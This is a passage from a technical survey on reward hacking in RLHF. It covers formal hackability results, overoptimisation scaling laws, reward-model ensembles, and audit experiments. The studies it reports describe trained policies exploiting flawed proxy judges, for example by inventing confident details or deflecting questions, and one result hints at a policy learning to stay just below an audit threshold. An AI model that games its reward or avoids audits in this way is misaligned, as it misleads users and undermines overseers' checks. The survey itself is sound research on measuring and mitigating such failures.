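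A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something the real goal does not. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward to an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. Suppose pursuing the real goal earns a reward of 100 but commits the agent to about 1,000 unrewarded steps, an average of roughly 0.1 per step. If the proxy gives 5 for each step spent at the instrumental goal, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever. An error one-twentieth the size of the real reward is therefore enough to stop the agent from pursuing the real goal.

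### A proxy that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask what would rule out such failures. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable, switching to a policy with a higher proxy score cannot lower the true reward.

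They prove that almost no proxy meets this standard. If the set of possible policies includes all small variations on some policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the set identically or if one of them assigns all of those policies the same value. Expected reward is a sum weighted by the policy's probabilities, so policies with the same expected reward lie on parallel flat surfaces. If the surfaces for two rewards are tilted differently, the rewards rank some pair of neighbouring policies in opposite orders.

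Even a judge that ranks all four summaries correctly is hackable. Suppose the proxy scores stay the same, but the fabricated summary has a true value of 0. A model that always writes the vague summary scores 0.40 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.50. A model that writes the accurate summary 46% of the time and the fabricated one 54% of the time scores higher on the proxy, at 0.414, but its true value is lower, at 0.46. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't prevent this, since that set also contains small variations in policy.

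Unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If all three matter equally, a proxy that rewards cleaning only two of them is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable. Raising the last room's value to 3 makes that proxy hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the last alone.

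Under this definition, any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward makes the proxy hackable, however small the disagreement and however unlikely it is to come up in training. The definition also covers harmless cases, such as a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value. Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They still conclude that learned reward models are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment.

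### Checking the proxy on ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less strict definition. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its corrected reward functions can't be hacked in this sense.

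The proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.80 on the base model's summaries. Maximising the proxy without a penalty would produce only fabricated summaries, with a true value of 0 instead of 0.44, so the proxy is hackable despite the high correlation. A developer could easily miss this, because a sample of 100 summaries has a 37% chance of containing no fabricated ones, and the correlation among the other three types is 0.93.

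The correlation does guarantee something for policies near the reference. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward, plus √(1−ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it, where ρ is the correlation. Moving to a new policy π can raise the average error by at most √χ², where

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1, summed over all outputs y

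It follows that

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1−ρ²) · χ²)] / ρ

For the summaries, converted back to the original scale, this guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19 at β = 0.2 (the actual gain is 0.26), 0.27 at β = 0.1 (actual 0.33) and 0.07 at β = 0.05 (actual 0.13). At β = 0.02 it no longer guarantees a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a penalty based on χ² rather than the KL divergence, because χ² grows much faster when a policy favours rare outputs. For a policy that always fabricates, χ² is 99 and the KL divergence is 4.6.

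Most developers measure a reward model's error on a test set, not its correlation with the true reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) relates this error to *regret*, how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. For a fixed distribution of test data, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any given level of error, a reward model can reach that level on some data distributions and still produce a policy with high regret.

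The summary example illustrates both parts of the result. A mean squared error below about 0.009 on the base model's output would ensure that nothing outscores the accurate summary, but the actual error, 0.02, is too high to guarantee this. If the base model fabricated only once in 10,000 attempts, the threshold would drop to about 0.0001, because a large error on such a rare output hardly affects the average. A language model assigns almost no probability to most of the texts it can write, so no practical test could show that the error is low enough.

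### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy away from these rare outputs, but whether it succeeds depends on how large the errors on them can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes *light-tailed* errors, where extreme values become rare very quickly, from *heavy-tailed* errors, where they become rare more slowly. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward with no more true utility than the base model.

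Suppose the proxy overrates one output in 100 million by 10,000. A policy that writes this output once in 1,000 attempts raises its average score by 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.01. If the proxy also overrates one output in a trillion by a million, writing that output once in 10,000 attempts raises the average score by 100, at a KL divergence of only about 0.002. More extreme outputs can therefore raise the score more with a smaller KL penalty, so no fixed β prevents the policy from learning to produce them. The rest of its text is the same as the base model's, so it is no more useful. With normally distributed errors, the same two policies would gain almost nothing, because an error that occurs once in a trillion outputs is only about seven standard deviations.

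Kwa and colleagues show that, with light-tailed errors, relaxing the KL penalty leads to arbitrarily high utility. This result also requires that utility has no ceiling and that the best-scoring outputs don't consist mainly of errors. The example of the four summaries breaks both conditions. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can't have heavy tails, but relaxing the penalty still ruins the outcome.

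Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models by searching for high-scoring texts, and the results were consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that heavy tails are common elsewhere and that future sources of reward may have them.

### How much a safe proxy has to contain

Developers of a powerful system might hope to make its proxy good enough that full optimisation is safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information this would take. It assumes that rewards depend only on the outcome, and that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward.

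Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two uninformed ones. An agent that acts at random, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, achieves nothing but does little damage, so its value is that of leaving the world as it was. An agent that competently maximises an unrelated reward rearranges the world arbitrarily, which is probably disastrous. They set a safety threshold between the values of these two agents and call any performance below it catastrophic.

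They prove that staying above the threshold requires the proxy to contain at least

(1 / p) × d bits of information about the true reward

Here p is the chance that the agent can bring about the most attainable outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face. The factor d is a KL divergence that grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The bound is a product because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to list about 1/p good outcomes.

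How demanding this is depends on the values assumed. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of about one in a million for optimising an unrelated reward (with an allowance for its variance), and p also one in a million, the bound is about nine million bits, or roughly a megabyte, which is hardly an obstacle. But for a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. The case for catastrophe depends on these informal estimates as much as on the proof.

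The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others. This rules out generalisation, which is the purpose of a reward model. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that p may be just as small for a group as for a single outcome, but they leave other forms of generalisation to future work. The bits may also come from any source, including the vast amount of human text that a language model learns from before anyone collects comparisons.

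A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information the developers can convey, some proxy, optimised to the right degree, beats doing nothing, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. The proof constrains optimisation with a KL penalty, as in the summary example. The law doesn't give developers a way to find the right degree.

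*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar idea informally and calls it the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". A proxy compresses many criteria into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score, and strong optimisation leads to whichever is easier to produce. The hypothesis organises examples from many systems but, unlike Marklund and colleagues' bound, makes no quantitative claim.

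### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

These results suggest that developers should make the proxy as accurate as they can, but its scores also need to vary. Razin and colleagues showed that training is slow even with a perfectly accurate proxy if the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's outputs, is low. For the four summaries, the reward variance is 0.032. If another judge ranked all four correctly but scored them 0.402, 0.401, 0.400 and 0.399, the push on the accurate summary's logit would be 0.00013 instead of 0.048.

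Razin and colleagues prove that a small initial gradient can't grow quickly, because low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small. In their most extreme theorem, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly raises it quickly because it scores one good output much higher than everything else.

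To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from a public data set. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its judgements, using different shares of outputs from the policy itself, and made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured the following (three of the five trained models are shown):

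| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the data set's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned proxies worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

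The negative figure is partly a product of the design, because the small set of reward models included one built to be accurate but give nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. Some of the effect may also depend on the algorithm, since they used a method that doesn't divide by the spread of each group's scores. GRPO does, so it would undo the effect of shrinking all the scores by the same factor, as long as they contain no noise that it would also magnify.

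Accuracy became more important as training went on. With a learned proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Training with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting point. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. Variance matters only for gradient-based training. If a developer instead samples many outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

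### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) classifies a reward model's errors by their effect on training. The analysis assumes one prompt, exact gradients and a policy that computes its logits from fixed features of each output. In the simplest case, where the features of different outputs are unrelated, the push on an output is, as derived earlier, its probability times the gap between its score and the mean score.

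An error is usually *benign* if the wrong score is below the policy's mean score at the start of training. For example, the judge overrates the padded summary by 0.1, but the summary's score of 0.3 is still below the mean of 0.42, so training makes it rarer. An error on an output that the policy rarely writes is also benign, because it has very little effect on training.

By this second criterion, the judge's worst mistake, giving the fabricated summary its top score, is harmless. After 40 steps along the exact gradient of the proxy score, with no KL penalty and a step size of 1, the policy writes the accurate summary more than 90% of the time and the fabricated one less than 1%. The fabricated summary takes over only after thousands of steps. The opening table shows where optimisation ends up at each β, not how long it takes. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a much shorter time. It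 requires the initial probability of the misjudged outputs to be exponentially smaller for longer training, and for the fabricated summary it would stop applying within the first step. In a real network, shared parameters could also make the fabricated summary spread sooner.

An error is *beneficial* if it keeps the policy from getting stuck on mediocre output. Suppose training uses the true values, but the base model writes the accurate summary only 1% of the time and the vague one 64%, while the other two summaries are as likely as before. The push is 0.065 on the vague summary and 0.006 on the accurate one, so the accurate summary becomes rarer at first, even though it has the highest reward. If the judge instead gives 1 to the accurate summary and 0 to the rest, the accurate summary becomes more common from the first step.

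Shang and colleagues prove that such a delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough. When the policy has concentrated on a mediocre output, its reward variance is close to zero, so the gradient almost vanishes. A proxy reward that underrates the mediocre output avoids this delay. The proof assumes that the features of different outputs are unrelated. If the best and mediocre outputs have similar features, progress on one may carry over to the other, and if their features are opposed, the policy may never reach the best output.

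The same analysis identifies two kinds of *harmful* error. Giving a bad output the highest score encourages reward hacking, while giving a common bad output a score above the mean but below the best can stall training without any visible hacking.

Partial credit usually means giving an intermediate score to a partly successful output. Shang and colleagues tested it by adding two requirements to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and training the language model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it met the two about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work well. In some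 cases, though, the model learned both requirements only with partial credit. An all-or-nothing reward gives no gradient until some response meets both requirements, so partial credit can be necessary for learning to start.

Shang and colleagues also built a new measure of accuracy that leaves out errors that are harmless in theory. It ignores a wrong ranking if every worse output scores below the policy's mean. They compared it with ordinary accuracy by training four language models against each of 13 reward models, again treating ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would give the largest true gain, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

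### Where the assumptions conflict

The theorems differ most in how far they assume optimisation goes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking, and Marklund and colleagues' information bound all concern a policy that has maximised the proxy. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues ask how much the true reward rises in a limited time. A wrong score for a rare output can therefore make the proxy fail in the first group of results and have a negligible effect in the second, without the two groups contradicting each other. Which group applies to a real system depends on how long its developers train it and how efficiently the training finds rare outputs. Skalse and colleagues avoid the question by allowing for every route optimisation could take, but their result then rules out nearly every proxy.

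The papers also make incompatible assumptions about the size of rewards. Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tail theorem needs scores with no upper limit, while Marklund and colleagues, Razin and colleagues, and Shang and colleagues all keep rewards between −1 and 1. Clipping a reward model's scores would therefore rule out the catastrophe in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, but the four summaries collapse even though their scores never exceed 1.

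A flawed proxy can be useful for a while. The summary example, the χ² bound, Goldilocks' Law and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's updated proxies all describe some region in which raising the proxy score also helps the person, but none of them lets a developer find the edge of that region from the score alone. The χ² bound comes closest, though it requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, including on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. Someone has to judge those outputs by a standard other than the proxy to estimate that correlation.

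## Experiments that optimise a reward model against a known standard

A reward model's most damaging errors are often on outputs that the starting policy rarely writes. Optimisation keeps producing new outputs of this kind, and paying people to judge them all would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the people with a large *gold reward* model, whose scores count as the truth within the experiment. The gold model labels the better output in each pair. The researchers fit a smaller proxy reward model to these labels and optimise a policy against the proxy alone. Because they can compute the gold reward for any output, they can see when it stops rising with the proxy score.

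### The rise and fall of the gold reward

For their gold reward, Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had built while training GPT-3 to follow instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

The researchers optimised against each proxy with PPO, usually without a KL penalty, and with *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy generates n outputs and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't alter the policy's parameters, only which outputs a user sees. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the original is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100.

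In the example of the four summaries, best-of-n with 16 draws raises the mean true value from 0.44 to 0.77, because most batches contain an accurate summary. With 100 draws, 63% of batches contain a fabricated summary, which best-of-n always selects, and the mean true value falls to 0.37.

Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in real language models. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

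best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a describes the early rise, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors pull the curve down later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Its formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold near that point. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

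Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed with the proxy's size while *b* fell steadily, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different ones gave a clear improvement.

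A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not exploit the proxy more. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same.

The gold reward can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse as outputs become less familiar. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every proxy gain would also be a gain in the gold score, so the gold reward would keep rising.

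Gao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if developers collected new comparisons and trained a new proxy during optimisation. If a and b stay the same and the distances from each round sum, k rounds increase the gain by b · d · log k. At the distance where the gain from a single round peaks, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. They did not test this, but it fits the finding by Christiano and colleagues that raters need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

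### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model to exploit. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the data set.

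All three methods overoptimised. As the constraint became weaker, the win rate first rose and then fell. Under the weaker constraints, policies did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the formula did.

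Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the weakness of DPO described earlier, where the loss lets probability move to outputs nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

The training statistics were poor predictors of the decline. Within each model size, a policy's win rate was almost unrelated to how accurately its implicit reward ranked pairs. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' design, people labelled the data and GPT-4 judged the outputs, so part of the measured decline could reflect disagreement between the two.

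### Combining several reward models

A policy should be less able to exploit several reward models at once if they make different mistakes. Suppose five models each have an independent 10% chance of overrating a bad output. Their median score is too high less than 1% of the time. If all five instead learned the same mistake from their training data, they are wrong together, and the median is too high 10% of the time.

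In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested such ensembles using a synthetic gold reward, with some labels reversed to imitate human error and a small KL penalty. Even with 25% label noise and 10,000 PPO steps, performance stayed close to its best level. They concluded that ensembles remove the need to stop training early.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion using human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random starting points, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries, for instance, the smallest models averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

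Optimisation exposed differences between reward models that this test had missed. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, including on outputs that models from other runs scored much lower. Ensembles of separately pretrained models therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both outperformed a single model.

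No ensemble removed errors that all its members shared. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Starting each reward model from a different random point changes how it fills gaps in the data, but all the models learn the same associations from the same raters' choices. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so their experiment contained few shared errors.

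An optimiser that prepares for the worst plausible reward function may be too cautious and reject real improvements. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which a standard method of this type reached a lower peak gold reward than ordinary PPO.

### How much optimisation the comparisons support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. In it, the gold reward of each possible output is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all outputs suit a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

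gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two limits. The first is that a policy that stays within K of one chosen without any knowledge of the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The second comes from the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and they give no information about the rest. The largest of N normal values is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which limits the gain even if the policy always writes the best output it has information about. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can reach the combined limit to within a constant factor.

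The KL divergence that developers allow should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million roughly doubles the useful KL divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Results were similar when they reweighted the same samples by the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

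A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the tests could not distinguish the two for the smallest proxies. This isn't surprising, since √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range tested. With error-free labels, the square root did better for the larger proxies. The experiments support the claim that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. They also involved no policy training and no human preferences.

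### Gains that the gold reward does not support

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a policy's proxy gain is real. They borrow the economic term *rent*, meaning income that a firm obtains without creating matching value. After putting both scores on a common scale, they define the unsupported share of the proxy gain as

1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy score)

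A share of 0 means that the whole gain is real, and a share above 1 means that the gold reward has fallen.

The researchers trained two small policies, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.2, against proxy reward models built on the same two open models. They trained the Qwen proxy on fewer comparisons so that both proxies ranked held-out pairs with the same accuracy, 79.8%. The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. They ran each of the four combinations of policy and proxy three times, for 600 steps each time, with a KL coefficient of 0.005.

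The proxy score rose steadily, while the gold reward rose and then levelled off. In one run with the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy, the gold reward stopped improving around step 370. By step 600, between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain was unsupported. Wang, Du and colleagues also asked the policies factual questions, and separately asked them about studies, laws, novels and towns that don't exist:

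| Policy and proxy | Unsupported share | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Details invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen with Qwen proxy | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen with Llama proxy | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama with Qwen proxy | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama with Llama proxy | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

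The two proxies were equally accurate but had different weaknesses. The Qwen proxy, much like the judge in the summary example, scored confident specifics higher than honest uncertainty, and policies trained on it invented details almost every time. Policies trained on the Llama proxy often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Neither proxy gave extra reward for agreeing with a user's mistake, and the policies did not do so more often.

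The gold reward stayed level even though the Llama policy's accuracy on the factual questions fell from 35% to 2%. The gold reward models do penalise invented details, but the prompts used to track the gold reward rarely included unanswerable questions, so the change barely affected the average.

Whether the proxy and policy came from the same model family mattered less than the researchers had expected. Proxies scored outputs from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but policies did not learn to exploit a related proxy any faster. The amount of training data mattered more. In best-of-64 sampling, the unsupported share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

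### Why the gold reward levelled off

Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues left out of most of their runs. When Gao and colleagues added the penalty, the gold reward at any given KL divergence stayed the same, but the policy stopped changing sooner. The penalty worked like early stopping, so the right penalty would stop the policy near the peak of the gold reward curve.

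The size of the penalty makes this plausible. By step 600 the policies had reached KL divergences of 112 to 261, so a penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 subtracted between 0.6 and 1.3 standard deviations from their reward. The direct evidence is weaker. In a single exploratory run with a coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. But this drop is small, and drops elsewhere in the study reached 0.10.

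Some of the plateau may be the flat top of Gao and colleagues' curve. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, a policy 25% past the peak distance, which means 56% more KL divergence, loses only 3% of its peak gain. At twice the peak distance, it loses 39%. A run that ends slightly past the peak would therefore look level, and a longer one might show a decline.

Aouad and colleagues' proof suggests that some proxies may also do less damage because they are better calibrated. The proxy in their proof scores each output at its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so an output gets an average score if the comparisons contain no information about it. A policy that optimises such a proxy gains as much gold reward as proxy reward on average, and both level off once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons. Gold reward declines only if the proxy gives high scores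 to outputs without support from the comparisons. The proxies in the rent study clearly did this to some extent, since around half of their gain was unsupported, so better calibration can't be the whole explanation.

The older and newer experiments also differ in their models, training algorithms and amounts of data, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Not all recent runs level off, either. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the proxy was a grader checking a list of criteria, the gold score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

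### Occasional checks with the gold reward

If a developer can afford an expensive, trustworthy judgement now and then, the question is how best to use it. Wang, Du and colleagues tested *audits* with the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy. During training, a program picks some outputs at random and replaces their proxy score with

gold score − F · (excess rent)

Rent is the proxy score minus the gold score, and the excess is the amount by which rent exceeds a tolerance set from ordinary outputs. F is the size of the fine. In three of the conditions, the audit rate times F was 1, so the expected fine was the same. An output whose rent exceeds the tolerance by 0.5 loses 25 points if audits are rare and 2.5 points if they are frequent.

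The gold reward was now part of training and no longer an independent check. The researchers therefore had two language models from another family compare the final outputs with those from before training:

| Outputs audited | Fine F | Win rate | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% at random | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% at random | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% at random | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
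| 5% at random | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| 8% chosen by a rule | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| All | 0 | 75.7% | below 0 |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones, and the win rate rose by about 4 points for every tenfold increase in the audit rate. Rare fines halved the unsupported share but hardly improved the outputs. The researchers attributed this partly to noise, because a few very large fines dominated the gradient in the steps where they occurred. Comparing the two conditions with 5% random audits suggests that the fine contributed more than the extra gold scores did.

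The rule-based audits checked outputs that the Qwen proxy scored far higher than the Llama proxy did. They produced the highest win rate of any partial scheme, but they used more audits than planned, and the gain per audit was about the same as for random audits. Slightly more outputs than expected fell just below the rule's threshold, as would happen if the policy were learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random audits was too uncertain to establish this.

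Two common remedies, penalising length and using the lower of the two proxies' scores, led to win rates of 60.4% and 61.4%, both worse than with no audits. The second result doesn't show that ensembles fail in general, since this one had only two members, and Eisenstein and colleagues had also found that taking the minimum was a poor way to combine scores.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also optimise a score by rewriting a model's prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with training a model's weights and with selecting among its outputs. In one production system that Wahi describes, a prompt change raised an AI judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

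Wahi argues that the risk of optimising a proxy by training, selection or prompting depends more on where the proxy's errors are than on how much the method can change the model. An exact calculation for five possible outputs, whose average true reward is 0.31 before optimisation, illustrates this. Training can change the model the most, shifting probability freely between the outputs under a KL penalty. Selection is best-of-n, and a prompt can only move all the outputs along one fixed direction by a limited amount.

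The first proxy overrates two poor outputs that the model writes 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. Under training, the true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Under selection, it reaches 0.68 with eight draws, then falls towards 0.10 as the number of draws grows. With the prompt, it ends at 0.60, because the prompt can't make the model write only the worst output.

The second proxy instead overrates a worthless output that the model already writes half the time. Training and selection reduce the true reward from the start, and the prompt lowers it to 0.04. Optimising an imperfect proxy therefore doesn't always make the true reward rise before it falls, and a method that can't change the model's behaviour much is still dangerous when the proxy overrates something the model already writes often.

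This is a calculation on invented numbers, and Wahi ran no new experiments with language models. Real prompts may not act like the restricted shift in the example. The comparison still identifies a practical difference between a KL penalty and a limit on prompt length. The penalty limits how much a model's behaviour changes, but a short prompt limit doesn't, because one added line can change behaviour greatly.

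### Errors in the gold reward

All of these experiments measure the intended goal with another model. Gao and colleagues note that their design therefore captures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved more wrong answers after RLHF, and a gold reward model trained on such judgements would have recorded an improvement.

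The gold reward may also share the proxy's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their main evaluator on the same comparisons as the smaller reward models, so they added a second judge that was not trained on those data. Wang, Du and colleagues compared their gold reward with judges from other model families, which agreed with it on 85% to 87% of the pairs they decided. This agreement makes a large hidden flaw less likely, but language models can share biases.

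Gao and colleagues give a small example of such an error. They asked a policy "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and applied best-of-n sampling. With n = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge", which scored 0.48 under the gold reward model. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

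## Experiments that differentiate through the reward model

Score-function gradients, also called *policy gradients*, use only the values of the reward. When the reward comes from a neural network, training can instead use the gradient of the reward directly. Developers did this first with image generators, because images consist of continuous values rather than tokens.

### Image generators

A *diffusion model* makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in a series of steps, often 50, using the same network each time. Each step is a differentiable function of the previous step's result, so the chain rule can carry the slope of the final score back through all the steps to the network's parameters.

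The main drawback is memory use. The program has to store the intermediate values of every step it differentiates, or recompute them during the backward pass. If one step needs 4 gigabytes, storing the values for 50 steps takes 200 gigabytes.

Three methods from 2023 reduced the memory this requires in different ways. ReFL, introduced by Xu and colleagues with the reward model ImageReward, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there and differentiates through only that prediction. DRaFT, by Clark and colleagues, differentiates through the whole chain or only the last few steps. AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, differentiates through a randomly chosen number of steps. Skipping the early steps saves memory but means they get no direct gradient from the reward, although updates still affect them because all the steps share one network.

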